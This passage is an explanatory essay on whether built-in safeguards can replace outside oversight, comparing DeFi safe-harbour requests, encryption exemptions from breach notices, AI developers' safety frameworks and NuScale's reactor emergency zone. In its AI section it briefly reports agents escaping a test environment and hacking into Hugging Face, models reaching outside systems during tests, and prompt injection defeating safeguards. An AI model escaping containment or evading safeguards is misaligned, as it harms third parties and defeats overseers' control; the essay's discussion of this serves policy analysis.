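# Built-in safeguards as a replacement for outside oversight in crypto, privacy and AI

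## What developers claim and what they ask for in return

Governments mostly control risky products through external oversight, which means checks by someone the developer does not control, such as licensing, inspections, audits, enforcement cases and lawsuits by injured customers. Some developers of crypto software, privacy technology and artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that they need less of this oversight because their products have built-in safeguards. A built-in safeguard is a protection that is part of how a product works, such as a restriction in the code, encryption, or an AI model's trained refusals of dangerous requests. The substitution claim is the argument that a built-in safeguard makes some form of external oversight unnecessary.

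In crypto, for example, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group, asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to exempt certain trading apps from registering as brokers. Their letter was titled *Recommendations Regarding a Safe Harbor for Applications from the Broker Registration Requirements* (2025). The apps are front ends for decentralised finance (DeFi), trading, lending and similar services that run through smart contracts. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and it runs automatically when someone calls it. The customer picks a token, an amount and a price. The app turns those choices into a command that the blockchain can read, the customer signs the command with a key that only the customer holds, and the smart contract carries out the trade. The app's developer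 never holds the customer's money. a16z crypto's *A safe harbor for software* calls such apps "neutral software programs".

The privacy claim is older. In late 1999 it came out that RealJukebox, a program for copying and downloading music, was secretly searching users' hard disks and reporting what it found to its maker, RealNetworks. The law professor Lawrence Lessig told the story a few months later in an essay, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*. RealNetworks first answered that it stored no data about individuals. If that was right, nobody could trace the information to a person, and privacy law had little to protect. The company was answering critics and did not ask a regulator for anything. It soon gave up the defence and promised to stop collecting the data, but firms that hold "anonymous" data still reason this way.

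OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2025), made the clearest early statement for AI in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. He asked Governor Gavin Newsom of California to treat developers of the most capable models as compliant with state requirements once they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI also has a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy for testing its most capable models and limiting their risks. In *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least 12 companies with one by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of the year. Under the usual framework, the developer tests a model in a way meant to draw out its full capabilities and compares the results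 with danger levels fixed in advance. If the model crosses one, the developer tightens security around the model's files, restricts access, or delays release. Most frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models acting autonomously.

Lehane's request is only partly a claim that built-in safeguards can replace outside oversight. He wanted California to give up its own check, but under his proposal an outside body would still exist, in Brussels or Washington. He argued that federal agencies could run tests that a state could not, because the tests need sensitive information and national security expertise.

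### The relief they want

The requests differ a good deal in strength. From weakest to strongest, they run roughly as follows.

1. A lighter tier of rules leaves the firm under the law with easier duties. Ann Cavoukian (2011), in *Privacy by Design in Law, Policy and Practice*, suggested that online marketers could for a time keep an opt-out system, instead of asking for consent first, if each customer's opt-out was easy to find, lasting and good across the whole company.
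2. A presumption of reasonable care means that a court or regulator assumes the firm was careful until someone proves otherwise. The crypto letter has a close relative of this, a rebuttable presumption that a trading interface is not a broker, according to Digital Money Box's *DeFi Education Fund, Andreesen Horowitz Demand SEC Create Blockchain 'Safe Harbor'*.
3. Deemed compliance treats a firm that meets one standard as having met another, as in Lehane's letter.
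4. A safe harbour protects a firm from liability or enforcement if it meets set conditions. This is the main request of a16z and the DeFi Education Fund, and SEC staff granted a version of it in April 2026 that lapses after five years, as Markets Media reported in *SEC Provides Safe Harbor for Digital Asset User Interfaces* (2026); an Illinois bill, SB 3444, would limit AI developers' liability on a similar pattern.
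5. Full exemption means that the rule does not apply at all. Supporters of the crypto proposal put the blockchain systems underneath the apps in this class, as "clearly excluded" from broker registration, in the words that Blockworks' *A16z and DeFi Education Fund propose 'safe harbor' policies for DeFi apps* quoted.

The order is approximate, since a narrow exemption can be worth less to a firm than a generous presumption. It also matters whether the relief is conditional, meaning that it applies only while the firm meets stated conditions and that the regulator can withdraw it. A safe harbour is conditional by definition, and someone, usually an external overseer, has to check that the conditions are met. So a developer who asks for a safe harbour is usually still asking for some oversight, though of a different kind and perhaps much less of it.

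The choice of condition can matter more than the rung. Lehane proposed that California treat a developer as compliant once it signed the European code or entered the federal agreement. He did not propose that the state check what the developer did afterwards. Cavoukian repeats a warning from the legal scholar Ira Rubinstein that fits this case well, which is that some firms join voluntary codes and only feign compliance, and others never join.

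Some requests for relief are based on cost rather than safeguards. In the same letter, Lehane asked California to exempt smaller developers from rules that big companies could better afford, and OpenAI (2025) repeated the point in a post the next day. The exemption may be sensible policy, but a start-up's small size doesn't make its model safer. OpenAI's position has since shifted. Nair (2026), in *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills*, reported that in September 2026 the company backed four California bills, including one on independent risk assessments and one setting standards for AI auditors, while it lobbied for national rules that would exempt start-ups and models that anyone can download.

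### "Nobody can" and "we will"

Developers make two different arguments for replacing outside oversight with built-in safeguards. Crypto and privacy developers often argue that nobody, including themselves, can do the harm. They say the developer of a trading app cannot take customers' money because the app never holds it, and the holder of anonymous records cannot expose anyone because the names have been removed. If this is true, the developer's honesty doesn't matter, because even a dishonest developer could not take the money.

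Outsiders can check such a claim by examining whether any of the product's code lets someone move the funds, whether anyone holds a key that would let them replace the program, or whether someone with a second set of data could match the records to names. Since the claim is that nobody can do these things, one counterexample disproves it, and outsiders can look for one without the developer's help if the code or data is public. Users have a harder time checking products that keep these private. RealJukebox's users could not see what the program was sending, and Lessig thought this was generally true online.

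The claim can also become false over time. Lessig warned against treating the internet's resistance to control as part of its nature, because "the code can change". An app that cannot access a customer's money now may be able to after an update, so evidence about the present code needs to come with evidence about who can change it.

Even a sound claim of this kind covers only the harm it names. Fletcher, Martinez and Schwarcz (2026) point out in *Regulating DeFi Platforms* that banks, brokers, exchanges and clearing houses do more than hold money. They also check who their customers are, keep capital against losses, make disclosures, and supply the records regulators use to watch for trouble. DeFi removes these firms, and showing that nobody can steal a deposit does not show that anything else does their other jobs. The three scholars would have the law require platforms to build replacements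 into their design and hold the people who build, run and maintain the platforms to account.

AI developers argue nearly the reverse, that a competent company is in charge of the model and will prevent the harm. They could hardly claim that nobody can misuse it. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that attackers given ten tries at prompt injection (feeding a model text written to get round its safeguards) succeeded about half the time. Developers therefore stack several safeguards, so that one may catch what another misses, and monitor how people use the model after release. This is a sensible way to reduce risk, but it works only as long as the company keeps doing it.

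Evidence for this second argument has to be about conduct, such as whether the company ran the tests it had promised, who had the authority to hold back a release when a model crossed a danger level, and whether they used it. Studying the model cannot settle these questions. Investigators need records and witnesses, and somebody needs the right to demand them. In California, for example, Newsom signed SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI, in September 2025 (Latham & Watkins, 2025). Fortune (2026) reported the following February that a watchdog group was accusing OpenAI of breaking that law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI says that it complied. Nobody can tell who is right until someone establishes what the company did, and a published policy does not help much with that. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that AI companies had kept their earlier voluntary commitments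 unevenly, doing best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing the files that make up their models.

The difference makes it awkward to apply a single rule to all three fields. The ability to halt a system in an emergency is good evidence for an AI company, because it shows that someone is in charge, but it may defeat the argument of a DeFi developer who has told a regulator that nobody controls the system.

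Neither argument fits open-weight AI models well, since anyone can download and alter them. The claim "we will prevent it" is weak because the original developer no longer controls the copies. The claim "nobody can" is also weak because, according to Bengio and colleagues, users can undo some techniques for removing dangerous knowledge by retraining a model on fewer than 100 examples.

### Where the idea comes from

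*Lex Informatica* (Reidenberg, 1998) was the first full legal treatment of the idea that design can regulate people as law does. Reidenberg argued that technical standards and system settings impose rules on network users, much as statutes do, and that policymakers should recognise and encourage these rules. Lessig made the idea famous a year later in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*. Grimmelmann (2005) names Reidenberg's article as the most important forerunner of Lessig's version, and Katyal (2022) calls Reidenberg's theory its backbone.

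Developers who like the slogan "code is law" tend to take only half of what Lessig said. He held that code regulates, and his example was proof of age online. One design lets a visitor prove that she is an adult without revealing anything else, while another also reveals her name, address and everything else on her card. Which one gets built depends on the incentives of the people who write it, and Lessig expected that code would not protect privacy if neither the market nor the law demanded it. He was willing to let the market develop first, but his position is close to the opposite of the claim that built-in safeguards can replace outside oversight. He wanted the public to have a say in what coders chose, and he thought that products should answer to constitutional values just as Acts of Congress do.

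Cavoukian's privacy by design, which means building data protection into a system from the start, has had a similar fate. She developed it in the 1990s as Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, when, as she recalled in a later paper for that office, most people in the field preferred strong regulation. She objected that regulation came too late, after the breach. In *Privacy by Design*, her statement of its seven principles, she wrote that the future of privacy could not rest "solely" on compliance with regulation, which still leaves regulation a role. Her 2011 white paper suggests rewarding firms that design well with safe harbours, but it also recommends outside audits and seals, and proposes that regulators impose privacy by design on firms that have failed to adopt it. The foreword, by the former US trade commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour, gives as an example Google's settlement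 over its social network Buzz, under which Google accepted a privacy programme and audits every two years for twenty years by a government-approved auditor.

The AI developers' argument comes from a different source, research on corporate crime. In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, Braithwaite (1982) started from the observation that companies' own inspections are often better than the government's. At one Australian plant of an American drug company, three company inspectors normally came unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew the date in advance. Company inspectors could also do things that officials legally could not. One quality manager slipped understrength samples into the laboratory's work to see whether his staff would report them or write down 100% out of habit.

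But John Braithwaite went on to argue that firms more capable of regulating themselves "are not necessarily more willing". Left alone, they would stop the violations that cost them money and some that cost them nothing, but would commonly ignore advice that would cost them money to follow. His remedy kept the company's inspectors but took away management's freedom to overrule them quietly. Each company would write its own rules, and a government agency would approve them or send them back after hearing from citizens' groups. Breaking the approved rules would be an offence. The company would pay for an independent compliance unit, which government inspectors would audit for toughness. If managers overruled the unit, its director would have to tell the agency, and would be criminally liable for keeping quiet. Firms too small to afford a unit would get ordinary government inspectors.

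Braithwaite revised the scheme for the fourth chapter of *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which he wrote with Ian Ayres. A frontier safety framework that a company adopts voluntarily matches the scheme's first step, in which the firm writes its own rules. It has none of the parts that Braithwaite added because he did not trust firms to follow those rules.

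## The case that safeguards can replace oversight

Braithwaite distrusted managers who had both the power to break a rule and a financial reason to do it. Crypto developers who want an exemption argue that nobody in their systems has both, so a regulator has nobody to watch.

### No middleman, no duty

The Solana Policy Institute, an advocacy group for the Solana blockchain, put this argument to the SEC after Commissioner Hester Peirce asked for public comments in December 2025. cryptonewz's *Solana Policy Institute Demands SEC Exemption for DeFi Developers* summarised the Institute's case: the software "does not hold funds, exercise discretion, or act on behalf of users". Step by step, the argument runs like this:

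1. The law puts duties on brokers, exchanges and clearing agencies because these firms hold other people's money or control their trades, and could abuse either power.
2. Where the customer keeps the assets and signs every transaction, nobody else has either power.
3. A duty meant to prevent an abuse serves no purpose where nobody can commit the abuse.
4. So people who write and publish such software should not have to register as brokers or exchanges.

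The Institute also said that many of these programs could not register even as alternative trading systems, the SEC's category for trading venues that are not full exchanges. Their developers would have to shut them down or put somebody in charge, and putting somebody in charge would bring back the risk that the rule exists to control.

The Institute wanted the SEC to keep its rules for anyone who holds customers' funds or controls how trades execute, whatever technology they use. But it wanted the SEC to confirm that publishing and maintaining non-custodial software (software that never holds the user's assets) is not running an exchange. It also wanted the SEC to narrow Rule 3b-16, which defines an exchange, to exclude passive tools and interfaces. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, was already sympathetic. He has argued against applying securities law to engineers simply for publishing code,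 according to cryptonewz.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. Step 2 is a factual claim about a particular program, and it is true of some programs. Step 1 is easier to dispute because it treats custody and control as the only reasons for regulating a broker. An advocate who wants the whole exemption has to show that the other jobs Fletcher, Martinez and Schwarcz listed are unnecessary or that something else now does them. But some rules are only about custody, such as the requirement that a broker keep customers' money apart from its own. The argument seems right about those rules, since a broker that doesn't hold customers' money can't mix it with its own.

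### Prevention, and code that makes no exceptions

Cavoukian's complaint that regulation arrives after the breach reflects a more general argument, also used by crypto developers, that a safeguard that works protects people better than the threat of punishment. Some harms are permanent. A thief who has copied a medical record keeps the copy whatever a court later decides, and stolen tokens can pass through a dozen accounts before the owner notices. Penalties deter only people who expect to be caught and have something to lose. A working safeguard stops the act whoever attempts it, including an anonymous thief in a country that will not extradite.

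It is hard to dispute that preventing harm is better than punishing it afterward, but this doesn't show that safeguards can replace oversight. A lock may be better than a fine at stopping burglary, but the fine can still be useful. The threat of a fine may also be why a firm built the safeguard. Much outside oversight, such as licensing and inspection, also takes place before any harm occurs. The argument therefore works best against enforcement cases and lawsuits, and gives a firm no reason to turn away an inspector who wants to check whether the safeguard works.

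Advocates also value code because it treats everyone alike. An agency that can inspect only one firm in ten has to choose which one, and its officials may choose badly or favour a friend. A smart contract applies the same terms to a bank and a student, and neither can negotiate an exception. If fairness means treating like cases alike, code is fairer than an official with discretion, and a regulator who adds discretion makes the system less fair.

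This is a good argument for rules that a programmer can state exactly, such as a limit on how much a customer may borrow against a deposit. Rules that use words like "reasonable" or "misleading" still need someone to judge each case. A program that allows no exceptions also can't make one for a customer whose key has been stolen. The argument hardly applies to AI models, which may refuse a dangerous request but grant it when it is worded differently.

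### What Huang and Altman said in September 2026

AI companies rely more on what they know and how fast they can act. Their argument, at full strength, is roughly this:

1. Making a powerful model safe is a technical problem.
2. The people who build the models understand that problem best, and they can change a model much faster than a legislature can change a law.
3. A company that sells an unsafe product loses customers and faces lawsuits, so it has good reason to use what it knows.
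4. So companies should decide when a model is safe enough to release, and new laws would add delay without adding safety.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made nearly all of this argument on 15 September 2026 at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's conference in San Francisco. "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations," he said (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). *Нам не потрібне регулювання ШІ — каже Дженсен Хуанг з Nvidia* (Сизов, 2026), in Ukrainian, gives the fullest account of his reasons. Huang holds that AI, though complicated, is still a computing system that people designed and can manage under existing laws, and that a company that doubts whether its product is safe should not release it. According to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* (Ingham, 2026), he said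 "The market forces are already there" and advised companies to run as fast as they could but "take a pause" if they felt they were losing control.

Some senior Republicans agree with him. Donald Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, have said that safety should mainly be the companies' job, according to a Chinese news report, 财联社's *AI安全之争愈演愈烈，黄仁勋：无需任何新法律* (2026).

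Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stated the third premise in a post on X: "Labs face significant liability if their models cause harm" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Sam Altman says world should trust AI firms to keep technology safe*). Liability is a real incentive, but lawsuits are a form of outside oversight, so his point supports relying on courts instead of regulators, not relying on safeguards alone. A company that asked legislators to limit its liability could not use this argument.

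Huang went into more detail a week later on Ezra Klein's podcast. OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reported that Huang saw this as two engineering problems, which were isolating agents properly during tests and telling them which ways of reaching their goal were off limits. He said that if the labs could not contain their experiments, "the answer is that we have to shut the labs down". He did not accept that competition was forcing anyone to release untested products, although Klein cited a letter in which more than 1,300 AI lab employees described intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone.

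The break-in is a problem for Huang's argument because it happened during testing. Advice not to ship a product cannot prevent damage that a model does before release, and customers cannot punish a company by refusing to buy something that is not yet on sale. The company would still be liable, but the victim would first have to discover the intrusion and trace it, and the company that ran the test may be the only one that knows about it.

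Huang's position is also milder than his Dreamforce line suggests. Roach (2026), in *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*, described him as not opposed to regulation, though Huang called the current debate a "distraction". On the podcast he supported third-party safety auditors. He said that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, that most AI labs put 80% into capability, and that he expected the labs' balance to flip. If his present figures are right, the companies best placed to make their models safe are spending most of their effort on capability.

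Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke at Dreamforce on the same day as Huang and asked for trust more directly. He said the world should trust that "we are going to do the right thing because ...". Martin reported him as saying that companies would "slow down or stop" if they could not keep "alignment and safety way ahead of capabilities". Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Sam Altman 'Confident' Industry Can Police AI Safety* (2026) reports that he was "very confident" the industry could develop the technology safely, though he also thought people were right to be afraid of it.

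One of Altman's examples supports outside oversight. According to 赵's Chinese-language account, *Altman：AI行业能够应对安全风险，媒体报道方式令人失望*, Altman credited the safety of air travel to a culture of reporting accidents, accumulated experience, and oversight by federal agencies. He wanted AI companies to develop a similar culture of open reporting, but airlines are required to report crashes.

OpenAI asked for compulsory rules in its written policy that month. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote on 9 September that AI systems that speed up AI research demand "more than voluntary commitments". Shah (2026) noted in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* that several developers' models had by then reached outside systems during tests. Lehane asked Congress for common testing, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules for reporting incidents.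 Standards that the industry wrote for itself would "complement—not replace" these. He observed that frontier labs now largely set their own rules, and he wanted public standards and independent verification to replace that arrangement. This is the reverse of the claim that safeguards can replace oversight. On the day of Altman's speech, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that Lehane had also endorsed the audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress. OpenAI had never before supported a federal mandate of that kind.

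Altman and Lehane can both be right if Altman meant only that the companies are able to make their models safe. A student can be confident of passing an exam and still think everyone should have to take it. But then Altman's confidence is not an argument against new laws. Huang is a better example of someone who thinks safeguards can replace oversight, though even he sees a role for auditors.

### The cost of complying

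Supporters of lighter rules also argue that heavy rules protect large firms from small rivals, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A licence application or an audit costs a firm with ten employees nearly as much as it costs one with a thousand. A safeguard in open-source code costs almost nothing to copy. If the safeguard protects the public as well as the rules do, it is the better choice because it also leaves the market open to small firms.

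Huang hinted at this in July, when he told Axios that some companies hoped for "regulations to their advantage" (*Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, 2026). The argument is probably strongest in crypto, where a single programmer may publish a tool without earning anything from it. Such a person cannot pay for a compliance department, and developers complain that they must choose between giving up the work and risking prosecution.

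For AI companies, the argument mostly supports a size threshold, such as the start-up exemption OpenAI wants, which spares small firms the burden while keeping the rule. Keeping the government out also doesn't guarantee an open market. That September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that the leading labs set safety standards together under a narrow waiver of competition law, without officials needing to take part. Ingham reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, told *The Times* this was "a cartel by any other name".

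### Encrypted data and breach notices

The best example of a safeguard replacing a legal duty comes from privacy law. A company that loses its customers' personal data usually has to tell them, so they can change passwords, watch their bank accounts or prepare for embarrassment. Many laws lift this duty if the company had encrypted the data and the thief did not get the key.

Encryption uses a key, in effect a very large random number, to turn a file into what looks like noise. To recover the file, someone without the key has to guess it. A common key length, 128 bits, allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a billion machines each trying a trillion keys a second would need about eleven billion years to try them all. A thief who steals only the encrypted file therefore learns little more than its approximate size. A company that wrote to its customers about such a theft would be asking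 them to guard against a danger that hardly exists, and people who get many such letters may stop reading them.

The first American breach-notification law, which took effect in California in 2003, exempted encrypted data. Every state now has a breach law, and most make some allowance for encryption. Tennessee removed the word "unencrypted" from its law in 2016, which seemed to end the exemption there, but restored the exemption a year later.

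Under Article 34 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a firm must tell people about a breach that is likely to put them at high risk. Article 34(3)(a) lifts that duty if the firm had protected the affected data in a way that makes it "unintelligible to any person who is not authorised to access it", and gives encryption as an example. The firm must still tell the regulator, normally within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

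The US rule for hospitals, health insurers and their contractors is the most exact. It requires notice only when a breach involves "unsecured" health information, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) decides what counts as secured. In 2009 guidance, HHS pointed firms to public encryption standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Massachusetts's statute requires an encryption key of at least 128 bits.

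A company that wants to rely on the exemption has to establish which files the thief took, that it had encrypted those files by a sound method, and that the key was somewhere else. A policy of encrypting laptops is not enough if somebody forgot to encrypt the stolen one. Under the US health rule, the company bears the burden of proving that it did not have to send notices. Under the GDPR, it must keep a record of every breach, including those it does not report. The regulator can use the record to check the company's decision and can order the company to inform the people affected.

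The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, gives an example in its guidelines of burglars who stole two tablets from a day-care centre. The tablets held children's names, birth dates and education records, but they were encrypted and switched off, and a strong password protected the app containing the data. The centre had a backup and sent a command to wipe the tablets as soon as it discovered the theft. In the Board's view, the centre had to record the theft internally but did not have to tell the regulator or the parents.

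The exemption can lapse if one of those facts changes, most obviously if the firm loses control of the key. Since 2017 California has required notice when a thief takes encrypted data along with a key or password that could open it, and HHS tells firms to store keys apart from the data. A weak password can also make data easy to decrypt, even when the cipher is strong. If the software derives the key from a password of eight lowercase letters, there are only about 209 billion possibilities, and a machine that tests a billion a second can try them all in under four minutes unless the software deliberately slows each guess.

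Encryption's protection also depends on whether the device is in use. HHS's 2016 guidance on ransomware explains that a properly encrypted laptop is safe if a thief takes it while it is switched off. If an employee has logged in and then opens an infected attachment, the laptop has already decrypted the files, and the attacker may be able to read them too. A firm can also lose the exemption later, so the European Board advises firms to reassess if somebody steals the key or finds a flaw in the encryption method. Encryption also doesn't help a patient whose hospital has lost its only copy of a record, which EU law counts as a breach in itself.

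### Why this exemption works

Part of the reason is that the exemption removes so little. A firm that encrypts its data does not have to notify its customers of one kind of theft. It must still keep the data secure, and a European regulator can still ask how the thief got in. If the exemption is a mistake in some case, customers lose only a warning. The Solana Policy Institute's test of custody and control may be as easy to check, but passing it would free a developer from many duties at once.

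The standard is also public, and the firms that benefit from it did not write it for themselves. NIST chose the most widely used cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard, through an open competition in which cryptographers from many countries spent years trying to break one another's designs. People therefore don't have to rely on a hospital's own judgment that the cipher it uses is secure.

Finally, an investigator can test the condition after the event by asking whether the firm had encrypted the disk and where it kept the key. The test is imperfect because the firm makes the first decision itself, and customers who never receive a letter do not know they have anything to complain about. This is why the duty to keep records matters. Anonymised data is harder to judge because someone can put the names back without a stolen key.

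No public standard or test lets outsiders check whether safety is "way ahead of capabilities", as Altman's promise to slow down or stop would require. Because the promise is voluntary, the company itself decides whether it has to stop. In his post six days earlier, Lehane had asked governments to help establish shared rules for that decision.

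## The case for lighter oversight earned by proof

A hospital that skips breach notices must be able to prove that it encrypted the stolen files, and the government can reject its proof. Some writers on regulation would apply the same approach to much bigger duties. A developer could claim that a built-in safeguard achieves what a rule is meant to achieve, but the rule would stay in force until the developer proved this to a regulator, and it would apply again if the proof stopped holding.

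In return, the developer can choose how to meet the regulator's limit on harm. The nuclear industry has taken this idea further than anyone in crypto or AI, because its regulator has been quantifying accident risk since the 1970s.

### NuScale and the ten-mile zone

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally requires an emergency planning zone about ten miles in radius around a nuclear power plant. The operator and local authorities must have plans to shelter or evacuate people inside the zone if a radioactive plume escapes. The distance comes from a 1978 study of possible accidents at the large reactors of the day, including those in which the core melts and the containment fails. The NRC made the distance a rule in 1980, after the accident at Three Mile Island, but allowed a different distance, case by case, for reactors producing no more than 250 megawatts of heat.

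NuScale, an Oregon company that designs small reactors, argued that its plants needed an emergency planning zone much smaller than ten miles. Each of its reactor modules produces a small fraction of a large reactor's heat and so holds far less radioactive material (NuScale, 2022). The module sits in an underground pool and sheds heat into the water by natural circulation, in which warm water rises without any need for electricity. After any of the accidents that designers must plan for, the plant would need no action by its operators for the first 72 hours. NuScale's argument is closer to the crypto developers' claim that nobody can do the harm than to the AI companies' claim that they will prevent it, because the cooling doesn't depend on the operators' competence.

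If the emergency planning zone shrank to the plant's own boundary, the owner would spend much less on emergency planning, and factories that buy the plant's heat could be built closer to it, according to World Nuclear News' *US regulator approves methodology for SMR emergency planning*. NuScale's *Understanding Emergency Planning Zones* also mentions a reduced need for sirens. People living a few miles away would therefore lose some protection, which they would need if the company's calculations were wrong.

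NuScale made its case as a quantified safety argument. An argument of this kind states the harm to avoid as a number, works out how often and how badly the safeguards could fail, and shows that the harm stays below the number. NuScale's method has four steps:

1. Analysts list the accidents that could release radiation. They use a probabilistic risk assessment, which follows each possible chain of failures and estimates how often it would happen. The list has to cover earthquakes and other outside hazards, accidents that hit several modules at once, and loss of cooling to used fuel.
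2. They drop the chains too rare to plan for. Earthquakes aside, the method keeps every chain that would damage a core more often than about once in ten million years.
3. For each accident that remains, computer models estimate how much radioactive material would escape and what dose a person would receive at each distance.
4. The edge of the zone is the shortest distance at which all the doses are acceptable.

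The acceptable radiation dose depends on the accident. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Safety Evaluation for NuScale Topical Report, TR-0915-17772* (2022), the limit is 1 rem for accidents that designers must plan for and for less severe core damage in which the containment holds. (The average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources.) For the worst accidents, in which the containment fails or the radiation bypasses it, the limit is a sudden whole-body dose of 200 rem, roughly where early injury begins. For the milder accidents, NuScale's own report gives a limit of 1 to 5 rem, the range in the Environmental Protection Agency's guide on when to protect the public.

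NuScale's limits follow the 1978 study, so the company accepted the regulator's measure of harm and disputed only the distance. An engineer can therefore test its claim to offer future neighbours "the same level of protection" as the ten-mile zone.

### What the regulator changed

The NRC's engineers tested the method and found a problem with how it handled earthquakes. The version NuScale submitted in August 2020 ignored any earthquake expected less than once in 100,000 years. The staff objected that this left out the kind of severe accident, with a large release, that the 1978 study had included. The objection was serious because earthquakes probably account for most of the risk at a NuScale plant. NuScale's *Response to Request for Additional Information* shows that the staff were still sending written questions about that version in April 2021. The company submitted a new version with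 a different threshold in June 2022.

The staff accepted the new version subject to eight conditions. Under the earthquake conditions, an applicant can use the threshold only at a site where the expected shaking is within what the NRC certified the design to withstand. The applicant must also show that the plant is as sturdy as NuScale assumed, first when it applies and again for the plant as built, before loading fuel. The advisory committee, a panel of experts separate from the NRC's staff, agreed that the method was adequate. NRC's *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval* dates the approved version to 26 October 2022.

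The approval covered a method for sizing the zone, not a specific distance, and applied only to NuScale's design. Each plant's owner will have to apply the method to a particular site. The committee expected the staff to check that work rigorously, partly because NuScale had not finished several items that might matter for risk when the NRC certified its original design. The rest of nuclear regulation, including licensing and inspection, still applies to a plant with a small zone.

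There are two reasons for caution. NuScale kept the new earthquake threshold confidential as a trade secret, so the NRC can judge it but the public cannot. And nobody can check a frequency of once in ten million years against experience, least of all for a design with no operating plant in the United States. The number depends on analysts having thought of everything. The committee also warned that in very small zones, within a mile of the reactor, the timing of a release and air movement around the buildings may matter more than distance. It recommended "defense in depth", the practice of keeping several independent protections in case one fails.

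The NRC had accepted similar reasoning before, when it let the owners of some closed reactors scale back their emergency planning. It had also agreed to exempt the Tennessee Valley Authority from the ten-mile zone for a possible plant at Clinch River in Tennessee if the reactor's possible release stayed within set bounds, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *NRC Staff Agrees Small Modular Reactors Won’t Need Large-Scale Emergency Zones*. TerraPower followed NuScale by sending the NRC its own method in March 2023, and X-energy described another in *Plume Exposure Pathway Emergency Planning Zone Sizing Methodology* (2024). In late 2023 the NRC adopted a general rule that lets developers of small and advanced reactors size their zones by calculated dose, with a limit of 1 rem over 96 hours.

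### Oklo's missing accidents

In January 2022, nine months before it approved NuScale's method, the NRC rejected a March 2020 application from Oklo, a California company, to build and run a very small reactor called Aurora at Idaho National Laboratory. The staff said the application still had significant gaps after repeated requests for information. Oklo had not adequately described the accidents Aurora might have, including how it had identified the worst credible one. It had also not properly justified how it classified the plant's systems and parts. That classification determines which ones safety depends on and how strictly the builder must check them.

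These gaps come at the start of a quantified safety argument. Without a convincing list of possible accidents, nobody can calculate the radiation doses, however small the reactor is. Oklo had not shown that Aurora was safe, but the NRC did not find that it was dangerous and left the company free to apply again.

Oklo was asking for much more than NuScale, since it wanted permission to build and operate a whole plant. Its case was also harder to make because Aurora was to be a fast reactor, without the water cooling used in every commercial reactor then running in the United States. The advisory committee noted in its NuScale letter that designs with little operating experience lack sound estimates of how often severe accidents happen. Engineering judgement may have to replace calculation for those designs, which can make even an excellent new safeguard hard to prove.

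### The 2025 order

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to reform the NRC. The order gave the agency at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and required it to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. It also required the NRC to reconsider the assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, raises the risk of cancer.

A deadline doesn't have to lower the standard of proof. The NRC took 22 months to reject Oklo's application, and a regulator can refuse an incomplete one sooner. Developers have a fair complaint if an agency keeps asking questions for years without making a decision. But a deadline puts more pressure on a regulator that has doubts and too few staff to resolve them.

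Other parts of the order more directly affect how safety is proved. Trump told the NRC to create a faster route for designs that the Departments of Energy or Defense have already tested, and not to re-examine risks they have already addressed. This is a form of deemed compliance, and how much it protects the public depends on how thoroughly the other department examined the design. The order also cut the advisory committee's work to the minimum the law requires, which leaves fewer people to catch what the staff miss. In August 2025 the Department of Energy chose Oklo for a pilot programme in which the department authorises test reactors itself, without an NRC licence.

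The measure of harm can change as well. If a regulator raised its dose limit from 1 rem to 5, the same reactor would qualify for a smaller zone without becoming safer. New science may justify such a change, but the developer would have proved nothing new. The NRC had already moved towards more flexible measures in October 2024, when it proposed Part 53, a separate set of licensing rules for advanced reactors. Under the proposal, applicants could suggest their own overall measure of a plant's risk for the NRC to approve.

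### Reading compliance from the ledger

A reactor developer proves its case at a few fixed moments, such as before loading fuel. Raphael Auer, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, proposed a way for financial firms to prove theirs continuously. In "embedded supervision", as Auer (2019), in *Embedded supervision*, called it, the supervisor stops collecting reports from firms and reads what it needs from the ledger on which they trade. It would work like this:

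1. Banks and other regulated firms trade tokens on a shared ledger. Each token stands for a real asset, such as a loan or a bond, and the law guarantees the link between the two.
2. The ledger is encrypted, but the firms give the supervisor access to the parts it needs, which may be single trades or only totals.
3. The supervisor's software adds up what each bank owns and owes, weights each item by its risk, and checks whether the bank holds as much capital as the international Basel III standards require.
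4. If it doesn't, the supervisor steps in as it would today.

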